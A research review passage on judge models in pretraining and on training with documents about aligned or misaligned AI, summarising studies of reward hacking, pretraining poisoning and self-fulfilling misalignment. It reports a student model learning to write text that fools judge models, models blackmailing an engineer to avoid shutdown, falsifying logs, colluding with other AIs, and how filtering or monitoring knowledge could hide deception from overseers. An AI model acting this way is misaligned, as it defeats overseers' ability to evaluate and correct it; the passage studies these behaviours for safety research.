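The full method raised safety by 12.3 points, but training on rewrites alone raised it by 11.5. The rewrites came from an 8B model trained to leave safe passages unchanged and make unsafe ones safe. Most of the safety gain therefore came from training on a stronger model's text, and the judge mainly improved quality.

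The judge mattered more in continued pretraining. Rewrites alone raised safety from 76.9 to 86.5, while the best version with a judge reached 91.1, though it also used 16 attempts. When the student trained on whichever was better, its own attempt or the rewrite, safety was 85.0, so the judge gave no improvement over rewrites alone.

Another weakness of the safety score is that poor writing can apparently look safe because it contains little that is recognizable as harmful. A model trained from scratch on the original text scored 85.2, well above the fully pretrained model's 76.9, although its writing lost nearly every quality comparison.

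When the student trained on one of its own attempts per passage, with no judge, its safety score reached 99.5, the highest in that set of experiments, but it produced meaningless strings of words and symbols. It won 2% of quality comparisons on ordinary text and did much worse on standard tests. The damage came from training on its own unfiltered output, not from exploiting a judge. But rewarding safety alone could produce the same kind of model, which is why Tan and colleagues combine the safety score with a quality score.

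### The judge as examiner

GPT-OSS-120B judged the student's attempts in the quality and factuality runs, and it also graded most of the final tests. A student that had learned to produce what this model scores highly would do well on those tests even if a human reader saw no improvement. The safety runs have less of this problem, since the 8B model judged the attempts and GPT-OSS-120B only graded the results. But the two models used the same instructions and may miss the same flaws.

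The judge makes mistakes. Tan and colleagues asked several models to look for false statements in 200 continuations taken from real documents. Without a reference text, GPT-OSS-120B labelled 21% of the continuations as definitely containing a false statement, while GPT-4o, given the same instructions, labelled 2% that way. To address this, the researchers showed the judge the original continuation, so part of the supervision in the factuality runs came from human-written text.

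Tests with fixed answers are more convincing, because the student can't do well on them by writing text that a judge rates highly. Training for quality raised the average on eight standard tests from 47.6 to 50.8. Training for factuality raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions from 22.4% to 27.7%, or from 35.9% to 42.5% with a different scoring method. These gains are much smaller than the jump in quality from 50.0 to 86.3.

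Tan and colleagues' 1.4B safety model scored 91.1 on safety and 73.6 on quality, compared with 71.0 and 66.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, a base model almost six times its size. They cite this result in response to the possible objection that the student simply absorbed the abilities of a much larger judge.

The comparison shows that size alone doesn't make a model safe, but a base model is a poor stand-in for the judge. A base model has learned to continue text of every kind, including harmful text, and the 8B base model was less safe than the 1.4B one. The judge had been post-trained as an assistant and then trained further to recognize unsafe passages. The student could have absorbed that expertise, so the relevant comparison is with the judge's own continuations of the same text. The 8B base model was also far more capable than the safety model, scoring 63.1 on the standard tests against 49.1.

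### Rewards for thinking before the next passage

Tan and colleagues also used a judge model in midtraining, to improve reasoning. They first used GPT-OSS-120B to insert short "thoughts" into ordinary and mathematical text, and trained an 8B Llama model on the result. In a second step, the 8B model wrote its own thoughts before predicting the next passage, and received a reward if the judge rated the prediction as a good enough match to the real text.

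After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, models were right this often, averaged over four mathematics tests and one science test:

| Midtraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Ordinary text | 16.5% |
| Text with inserted thoughts | 33.5% |
| The same, then rewards from the judge | 37.9% |

As with the rewrites, most of the gain came from text written by a stronger model. The judge's rewards added about four points. With Qwen3-8B, a stronger base model, training on the inserted thoughts lowered mathematics scores, and the rewards only restored them to about their original level.

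This kind of judging may suit a weak supervisor because the real document provides the answer. The judge only has to decide whether two passages agree, which can be much easier than deciding whether one of them is true. Tan and colleagues used a 120B judge throughout, so we don't know how much weaker the judge could be and still work.

### Weaker and stronger judges

Some of their other experiments vary the judge. An off-the-shelf Llama 3.1 8B model was useless for judging quality. It was right between 45% and 56% of the time when telling real continuations from deliberately spoiled ones, depending on the source of the text, and it tended to choose whichever continuation seemed more complete. A 70B model from the same family was right 66% to 85% of the time.

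Fine-tuning on examples from the 70B model brought the 8B judge above 90%. For safety, the examples were verdicts on which eight judgments by the 70B model agreed. For quality, the 70B model only had to make good text worse, so the right answer was known in advance. A weaker model might be able to do this too.

When the fine-tuned 8B model was the quality judge, the student won 72.1% of comparisons, against 84.3% with the 120B judge. The gap may be exaggerated, since the 120B model also decided the comparisons. On the standard tests, the 8B judge led to a gain of 2.8 points over ordinary continued pretraining, about two thirds of the 4.3-point gain with the 120B judge.

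In a safety experiment, the smaller judge did better. On requests that a model should refuse, 53.5% of the student's answers were safe with the 8B judge, compared with 45.5% with the 120B judge. Specialization can apparently make up for a judge's smaller size. But in some of these runs, the 8B judge voted eight times on each attempt and the 120B judge voted once, so the comparison wasn't fully controlled. Both judges were also several times larger than the student.

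Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested judges that were smaller than their students, though only in post-training. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of good judgment, trained judges of 1.7B to 14B parameters to predict its scores, and used each judge to reward students of 4B to 8B parameters.

Judges that gave a score without reasoning first all failed in the end. The students' scores from their own judge rose almost to the maximum, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and let the GPT-OSS-120B scores peak higher, but neither they nor a penalty for moving too far from the original model prevented it.

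An 8B student trained with a 4B judge that reasoned before scoring stopped doing what users asked and learned to write text that persuaded judge models to give it high scores. The researchers discovered this when they read its answers. Judges that reasoned had seemed to solve the problem, because students trained with them got higher and higher scores from GPT-OSS-120B as well. The 8B student's text also worked on GPT-4.1 in a separate benchmark, where the student beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

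A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers predicted these outcomes poorly. A 14B judge with written criteria agreed with GPT-OSS-120B more closely than the 4B reasoning judge did (89.7 versus 85.9, where 100 is perfect), but students still exploited it. Accuracy matters less once training pushes a student toward the answers that the judge scores wrongly. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures a judge's usefulness in training separately from its accuracy. One measure is how often a judge gives every answer to a question the same score, which leaves the student nothing to learn from.

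These results make Meta's choice of GPT-OSS-120B as examiner more worrying, because it is one of the models that Liu and colleagues' student fooled. That student's exploitation appeared after 700 to 1,000 training steps, and Meta's main runs lasted 2,000. Meta's students also improved on tests with fixed answers, so they probably didn't learn only to fool the judge, but some of the gain in quality may have come from fooling it.

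### Letting each generation judge the next

Self-Improving Pretraining becomes a weak-to-strong method if developers use it repeatedly. Tan and colleagues expect the judge to come from an earlier round of the same process. Each finished model would judge the pretraining of a more capable successor. The judge would be more capable than its student early in pretraining but less capable by the end.

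One of their experiments gives some reason for optimism. They trained the 1.4B model to follow each continuation with a verdict on whether it was safe, using the 8B judge's verdicts as examples. The model then wrote eight continuations for each test passage and picked one using its own verdicts. Its choices were safe 98.2% of the time, compared with 97.0% when the 8B judge picked and 99.4% when the examiner did.

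Here a student learned from a supervisor's judgments and chose better than the supervisor. But the student was the smaller model, and most of its advantage came from one of the five tests, which used requests that a model should refuse. The student had no advantage when training used four attempts per passage instead of 16.

The same experiment suggests that a well-behaved model may be a bad judge of its successor. As the student became safer, it produced fewer unsafe continuations to learn from. Unless the researchers balanced the examples, it judged almost everything safe, and it flagged fewer than 10% of passages in a test set where half were unsafe.

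Judge models could also pass biases from one base model to the next. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares how highly reward models built on Llama and Gemma base models score different words. The Gemma-based models favored words about individual agency, such as "choice", and the Llama-based models favored words about social ties, such as "families". In some reward models, a clear difference remained after training on more than 630,000 human preferences. If each judge's scores shape the next base model, such a bias might persist or grow, although the paper does not test several generations.

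A direct test would use a judge that is weaker than the finished student, such as a 1.4B assistant judging the pretraining of an 8B model. The judge must not have learned from a stronger model's judgments, and the candidates must not include a stronger model's rewrites, since either would bring in strong supervision. The test would also need three comparison runs of the same student: one with ordinary pretraining, one with random scores, and one with a strong judge as the ceiling. The evaluation should combine grades from people or an unrelated judge model with tests that have fixed answers.

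The experimenters could also give the judge a known blind spot, for instance by training it to treat sarcastic insults as harmless. If the student produced fewer sarcastic insults than the model with ordinary pretraining, it would have learned something more general than the judge's standard. If it produced more, it would have learned to exploit the judge's mistake. The experimenters could then have the 8B model judge an even larger one to see whether the blind spot shrinks or grows from one generation to the next.

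## Pretraining and midtraining experiments with documents about AI behaviour

Training text can also influence a model by describing how AI systems behave. Novels, news reports and safety research often describe machines that deceive their makers or resist being switched off. A model that learns from such text what an AI assistant is like may behave the same way when it acts as one. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against what developers and users intend.

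Developers might use the same mechanism to their advantage by adding documents in which AI systems behave well. This signal is less direct than conditional training, because no scorer rates the documents or anything the model writes. In experiments, such documents have strongly affected how models answer questions about AI behaviour, but their effects on what models do have been less consistent and depend heavily on later training.

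### Four models that read different things about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and 50 billion tokens in midtraining. The first model was trained on ordinary text, and the second on text from which a filter had removed most mentions of AI. The third was trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents about misaligned AI systems, and the fourth on ordinary text plus synthetic documents about aligned ones. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of each stage, which was 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 0.5 billion in midtraining.

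The filter used a word list to remove any document that contained a term such as "Skynet" or "OpenAI", or that combined a word for an intelligent machine with a negative word such as "manipulates". It removed 9.3% of the pretraining text and 7.9% of the midtraining text, which the researchers replaced by repeating some of the remaining documents.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions to measure misalignment, based on writing about AI safety. Each question gives the model being tested a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can either make the successor share the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from the people who test it. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which a model picks the misaligned action, averaged over four question layouts and both orders of the options.

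The synthetic documents matched 2,671 of these questions, which Claude wrote based on articles, essays and podcasts. For each one, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind, in forms such as news stories, research papers and film plots. Every document describes an AI facing a similar choice and why it rejected the alternative. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The researchers used these held-out questions to test whether the effect extends to new situations, although the format and kinds of risk are the same as in the first set.

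The table shows the misalignment scores before and after post-training, without any instruction about how to behave:

| Training text | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, matched | After post-training, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| With documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
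| With documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Among the base models, documents about aligned AI had by far the largest effect, which was almost as large on held-out questions. Filtering helped much less. Documents about misaligned AI raised the score by six points on matched questions but did not raise it on held-out ones.

With two options, random guessing scores 50%, and so does always picking the first option, because the researchers also reverse the order. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest tendency to favour one position, so its 45% may partly reflect confusion about the task. That makes the 45% weak evidence that ordinary text about AI gives a model a preference for misaligned actions. The 9% is much harder to explain as confusion.

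The clearest evidence that bad examples can do harm comes from other versions of the model, which received the documents about misaligned AI only late in training. The base model scored 67% on matched questions and 60% on held-out ones when these documents appeared only in midtraining, and 74% and 68% when they appeared only in a short extra stage after midtraining. These scores are well above chance, even though the late versions were trained on about a tenth as many of the documents as the model that received them throughout training.

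### What remained after identical post-training

Tice and colleagues gave every model the same post-training, which was fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by direct preference optimization on 270,000 pairs of replies. Both stages included safety examples. The model trained on documents about aligned AI remained the least misaligned, with a misalignment score of 13% on matched questions, compared with 35% for the model trained on ordinary text.

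That model had scored 9% before post-training, so post-training made it slightly worse. The researchers suspect this happened because their documents were about AI systems that deceive people or seek power, whereas the safety examples in post-training were mostly about toxic language and requests for dangerous information. When the models were told to be helpful, honest and harmless, this one scored 9% again, and the one trained on ordinary text scored 34%.

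The model trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout training also ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, at 27% compared with 35%. This doesn't fit the simple idea that training a model on documents about misaligned AI makes it misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. But the versions trained on the same kind of document only late in training scored about 45% after post-training. The researchers couldn't afford to repeat their training runs with different random seeds, so some of this pattern could be due to chance.

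The benefits of the aligned documents persisted through another 728 million tokens of training on Python code and multiple-choice questions, which left the scores roughly unchanged. However, training on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports made all four models broadly misaligned, and none was consistently less affected than the others.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, that a small share of the pretraining text can have effects that last through post-training. They inserted documents designed to produce four kinds of unwanted behaviour, and three of these were still measurable after post-training when the documents made up only 0.1% of the pretraining data.

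The aligned documents may also have lowered accuracy on standard tests. After post-training, average accuracy on seven tests was 49% for the model trained on ordinary text, 47% for the one with aligned documents added only late, and 45% for the one with them throughout. With one run of each model, it is hard to tell how much of this difference the documents caused.

### How close the documents were to the test

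The researchers wrote the documents to match the test, so the large fall in the score partly reflects how similar the two were. They also tried stories less closely related to the test, including a set of public-domain novels rewritten to add a kind AI character, such as a loyal companion for Huckleberry Finn. These stories did much worse than the targeted documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that most of a story's text is about plot and scenery, and that a 6.9B model may not be able to generalize from everyday kindness to a decision about its successor.

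This is a stronger form of the pretraining leakage in the 2023 experiments, where students had probably read questions like those in the test. Here the experimenters supplied the relevant text themselves. The held-out questions rule out simple memorization of the matched scenarios, but the model could still have learned something like "in questions about AI systems, the cautious option is the right one", which would lower its score without much changing how it acts.

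The aligned option is easy for a capable model to identify. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Tice and colleagues treat this as a sign that the questions are valid. It also means a model can do well on them by knowing which answer people want.

### OpenAI's experiment with a reasoning model

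OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) addresses three questions that the first study left open: whether such effects appear in models closer to the frontier, whether they survive reasoning training, and whether they show up when a model carries out realistic tasks.

OpenAI researchers started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number about misaligned AI. They trained a third copy on neither set. They then applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to all three, using mathematics, coding and other reasoning questions. They left out safety training so it wouldn't obscure the documents' effect. The three models ended up about equally capable.

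OpenAI compared them on three groups of tests, each further from the documents than the one before:

| Test | Aligned or misaligned documents | Compared with no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues' questions | Aligned documents gave better scores | The model without documents was in between |
| Seven chat tests | No consistent difference | Both kinds of document gave equal or better scores |
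| Agent tasks | No consistent difference | No significant difference on average |

The seven chat tests measured, among other things, deception in conversations adapted from real ChatGPT use and compliance with OpenAI's written rules for its models. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored clearly differently on only two of them. The model trained on aligned documents behaved better in a scenario where a model can avoid replacement by blackmailing someone, while the model trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing.

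The agent tasks included chances to break rules secretly, and coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The model trained on aligned documents behaved best on two tests, one about falsifying logs and one about colluding with another AI, and worst on a test about checking long documents.

The effect also appeared in a larger model, but it was smaller than in the first study, and all three models chose the aligned action much more often than Tice and colleagues' models had. On the original questions, the effect persisted after reasoning training. It did not extend to realistic agent tasks, and on most of the chat tests, further reinforcement learning improved behaviour more than the choice of documents did.

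The two studies' results agree where they used the same questions, but the researchers disagree about how much those questions matter. Tice and colleagues recommend that developers pretrain for alignment as well as for capability, and they acknowledge that their models were too weak for agent tasks. OpenAI ran those tasks and found no meaningful benefit from this set of documents.

The chat results are also puzzling because both kinds of document seemed to help. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment makes the subject more prominent to the model, however the AI in the text behaves. That is possible, but the comparison model had no extra text. A fourth copy trained on 340 million tokens about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would show whether the subject mattered.

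The negative result is also limited, because OpenAI used much less synthetic text than the 5.5 billion tokens in the original experiment and added it only after pretraining, without mixing in other data. The researchers say that more text, different text or an earlier start might work better.

### Documents that changed what models did

Two studies from Anthropic tested other kinds of document and got much better results on agent tasks. In the main test in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a model acts as the email agent of a fictional company and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of the character and values it wants Claude to have), together with stories about admirable AI characters, reduced the rate at which the model blackmailed the engineer from 65%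 to 19%.

Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. They gave the characters' reasons as well as their actions. By contrast, stories produced weak results in Tice and colleagues' study, but the Claude models are far more capable and may be better at drawing a general lesson from a story.

Kutasov and colleagues also found evidence for the mechanism behind self-fulfilling misalignment. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of these scenarios when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. The researchers suggest that safety training had shaped the Claude character in particular, and that when a situation was unlike that training, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect from AI systems in fiction.

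The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, which seems to contradict OpenAI's result, but Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in mathematics and coding. Anthropic's was an easier test of whether the improvement would last, because the training pushed in the same direction. The documents still made a difference, since a comparison model trained without them went through the same reinforcement learning and ended up worse.

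In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied how documents change what a model learns from later examples. They trained one Llama model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences as a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that explained them as a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both models on identical conversations that expressed those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The cheese examples fitted both explanations, and the documents determined which one each model adopted.

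They then applied this to agent tasks similar to the blackmail test, using documents that explained why a model should accept being replaced. Combining the documents with fine-tuning on good conversations lowered the rate of misaligned actions from 68% to 5% in one 32B Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither step alone lowered the rate as much. Without the documents, fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning lowered the rates to 48% and 14%.

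OpenAI's experiment deliberately left out safety training, so it had no equivalent of those good conversations. Its documents may have changed what the model knew about aligned behaviour, without any later training to connect that knowledge to how the model itself behaved. The experiments also used different documents, so this is only one possible explanation.

Other attempts suggest that the method is hard to make work. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes weeks of failures, often with severe losses of ability, before midtraining on documents improved Gemini 3 Flash on most of the behaviour tests. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used documents to teach models that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a marked context. This worked in a 120B model but not reliably in 30B and 550B models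 from the same family.

### Adding the documents early or late

Adding documents at the end costs a developer the least, since it doesn't require a new pretraining run. In Tice and colleagues' base models, late documents about aligned AI worked even better than documents throughout training. After post-training, however, the model with documents throughout did best, scoring 13% (lower is better). The model that had them only in an extra stage after midtraining scored 15%, and the model that had them only in midtraining scored 24%.

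This comparison confounds timing with quantity, because the late versions had about 0.5 billion tokens of documents instead of 5.5 billion. In the LessWrong discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, a commenter asked for the missing control, a normally pretrained model that is then trained on the same number and kind of documents.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) inserts a short comment into about 10% of the documents in its pretraining data. In each comment, an assistant judges what it has just read in the first person, guided by a written constitution. The paper compares a 3B model trained on these comments throughout 500 billion tokens of pretraining with another 3B model trained on the same comments only at the end.

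Starting early clearly affected the models' values. On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the model with early comments chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often. In smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, the difference was only about four points. Adding the comments at the end worked at least as well as adding them early for making models resist users' attempts to get harmful answers.

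The advantage on the dilemmas also depended on post-training, appearing only when the fine-tuning conversations had an assistant who reflected in the same style. Further training on chemistry texts weakened the models' values but left the early model ahead. Minder and colleagues have not yet tested whether the advantage persists after reinforcement learning, where OpenAI's result was most discouraging. They also measured values from the probabilities that models gave to fixed options, so their results share the main weakness of the original questions.

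### Whether post-training dominates

The most direct objection to this approach is that post-training decides how a model behaves, so whatever the documents taught will be lost. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which this happens. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. The AI can either follow a charter that shares out the work by rules that ignore price, or choose the cheapest crew.

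The experiment with their largest model, which has about 110 billion parameters, went as follows:

1. One copy trained on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers that follow the charter. Another trained on documents about dispatchers that minimize cost.
2. Both copies learned to follow instructions.
3. Both then trained on the same 8,192 examples of assigning crews. In every example, the charter and the price pointed to the same crew.
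4. The researchers tested the models on cases where the two pointed to different crews.

The first copy followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. As in the cheese experiment, the examples were consistent with both behaviours, and the documents determined which one each copy learned.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases that contradicted the documents. The model trained on documents about the charter now followed it only 13% of the time. The other model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

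The 164 contrary examples, 2% of the total, determined which rule the model learned because the other 98% fit both rules. A model that always chose the cheapest crew would get all 8,192 examples right, while one that always followed the charter would get the 164 wrong. The result shows that documents can determine which rule a model follows when later training examples fit more than one, but have little effect when the examples that distinguish between the rules consistently contradict the documents.

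This matters for weak supervision because a weak supervisor is likely to supply this kind of evidence. Suppose human reviewers reward honest answers except when an honest answer would embarrass them, and those cases make up 2% of the examples. The rule "be honest unless it embarrasses the reviewer" then fits all of the model's training, and documents about honest AI may not stop the model from learning it.

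Documents were also a poor substitute for fine-tuning examples. Two of the charter's rules appeared in the documents but never determined the correct answer in a fine-tuning example. Even when all the fine-tuning examples favoured the charter, the largest model followed these two rules only 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated text. The gain shrank when the researchers removed documents that showed the two rules in use and kept only descriptions of them.

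Defenders of the approach can reply that its effects sometimes lasted. In Tice and colleagues' models, they persisted through post-training on more than two million conversations, and in Anthropic's models they persisted through reinforcement learning. Neither kind of post-training consistently contradicted the documents. The studies suggest that documents matter most where later training is ambiguous or doesn't cover a situation. Such gaps will always exist, because no developer can demonstrate the right behaviour for every situation. But to rely on documents there, a developer would have to know that the rest of the training doesn't consistently contradict them.

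Most of Baines and colleagues' results come from one run per condition in an artificial setting, and they say that leading developers probably have better methods. Sam and colleagues, who used safety data rather than documents about AI, found that the benefits of starting at the right time were clearest after further fine-tuning on harmless data. This also suggests that early training can affect what happens later.

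### Whether answers predict conduct

A second doubt concerns the measurements. Just as a person can describe good manners and still be rude, a model that picks the aligned answer on a questionnaire may act differently when it has tools and a goal.

Two of Baines and colleagues' models had read about the charter, one with the 164 contrary examples and one without. They knew its rules equally well and claimed about equally often to prefer rules to profit, but one followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, models that wrote out their reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew.

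Google DeepMind saw the same gap during development. Its early models could list the traits the documents described before they reliably showed them in conversation. Models' answers to questions about values therefore seem to change sooner than their behaviour does, and a developer who relied on those answers would stop training too early.

There is also some evidence that questionnaires are useful for catching bad models. When Tice and colleagues deliberately made models misaligned by training them on harmful advice, the models' scores on the questionnaire rose substantially, so the questions can detect at least one kind of general misalignment. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which answered open-ended questions more in line with the constitution tended to blackmail less. These results are weaker evidence that a model with a good score is safe, because several of the models above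 gave good answers but behaved badly.

### Whether filtering hides warning signs

Filtering could also make deception harder to detect. Suppose a developer filters out every discussion of AI systems that deceive their overseers, and reinforcement learning later rewards the model for hiding its mistakes. The model may still learn to hide them, but it would lack familiar words for this behaviour, so its written reasoning might give monitors less to notice. Its answers to questions about deception would look innocent too, because its training data never covered the subject.

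None of these studies tested this directly, but Tice and colleagues think their filtered model probably lacked knowledge of the considerations behind harmful actions, because its training data contained almost nothing about AI systems in high-stakes situations. OpenAI raises a related concern that adding documents might make a model better at recognizing tests instead of better behaved, or make its reasoning harder to monitor. It recommends that future studies measure both.

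Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic saw a test lose its value in a similar way. They trained a model on scenarios very similar to the blackmail test, and the model's misalignment rate on that test fell, but its misalignment on a separate, broader audit did not. They call such training risky because it removes little of the misalignment and makes what remains harder to detect.

Some filtering could instead make oversight easier. Tice and colleagues give the example of removing detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, since these could help a model work out when it is being monitored. This narrow filter would leave the model's general knowledge of deception intact.

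The results also suggest that broad filtering isn't worth the effort. After post-training, models trained with aligned documents scored 13% when the rest of their training text was unfiltered and 16% when it was filtered. A developer can therefore leave discussions of misaligned AI in the training text and still get the benefit of the added documents. Keeping some behaviour tests away from everyone who writes or selects the documents would also help preserve the warning signs.

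### Measuring supervision without a score

People choose these documents, and future models may be far more capable than people, so the approach could become a form of weak supervision. In most of the experiments so far, though, a model stronger than the student wrote the text. Tice and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and several open models of up to 32B parameters to write training text for a 6.9B student. Minder and colleagues used a 35B model to write comments for a 3B student, and Google DeepMind used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write text for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

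It is also unclear whose ability determines how weak the supervision is. The same group of models wrote about both aligned and misaligned AI on request, so the signal came from the researchers' instructions rather than from how those models would have behaved themselves. A weak supervisor here is someone whose idea of good behaviour is mistaken or incomplete, and none of these studies varied how accurate or complete that idea was.

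With no supervisor's score for the student to beat and no ceiling, PGR can't be calculated here.

One possible substitute compares documents from a weak writer with documents from a strong one. Experimenters would train three copies of a model, one with each set of documents and one with the same amount of unrelated text, give all three the same post-training, and calculate

(unrelated − weak) / (unrelated − strong)

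where each term is a rate of misaligned actions. If the rates were 45% with unrelated text, 18% with the weak writer's documents and 9% with the strong writer's, the result would be 27/36 = 0.75. The weak writer's documents would have had three quarters of the effect of the strong writer's. Like PGR, this becomes unstable when the denominator is small. The weak writer could also take the same test, which would show whether the student behaved better than its supervisor. At the scale of Tice and colleagues' models, a complete training run costs about $35,000, so the comparison is affordable.

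Another substitute is how much later supervision the documents replace. Li and colleagues found that models trained on their documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach a similar rate of misaligned actions. This measure needs no ceiling, and it is useful to developers because good examples are expensive. It stops being informative when fine-tuning alone can bring the rate close to zero, as it did for one of their models given enough examples with written reasoning.

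Experimenters could also count how many contrary examples it takes to cancel the documents' effect. For Baines and colleagues' charter documents, 164 contrary examples out of 8,192 were more than enough. Documents whose effect lasted through 1,000 would be more useful under a supervisor who makes systematic mistakes. This measure works only if the test records what the model does, because the models that no longer followed the charter still endorsed it when asked.
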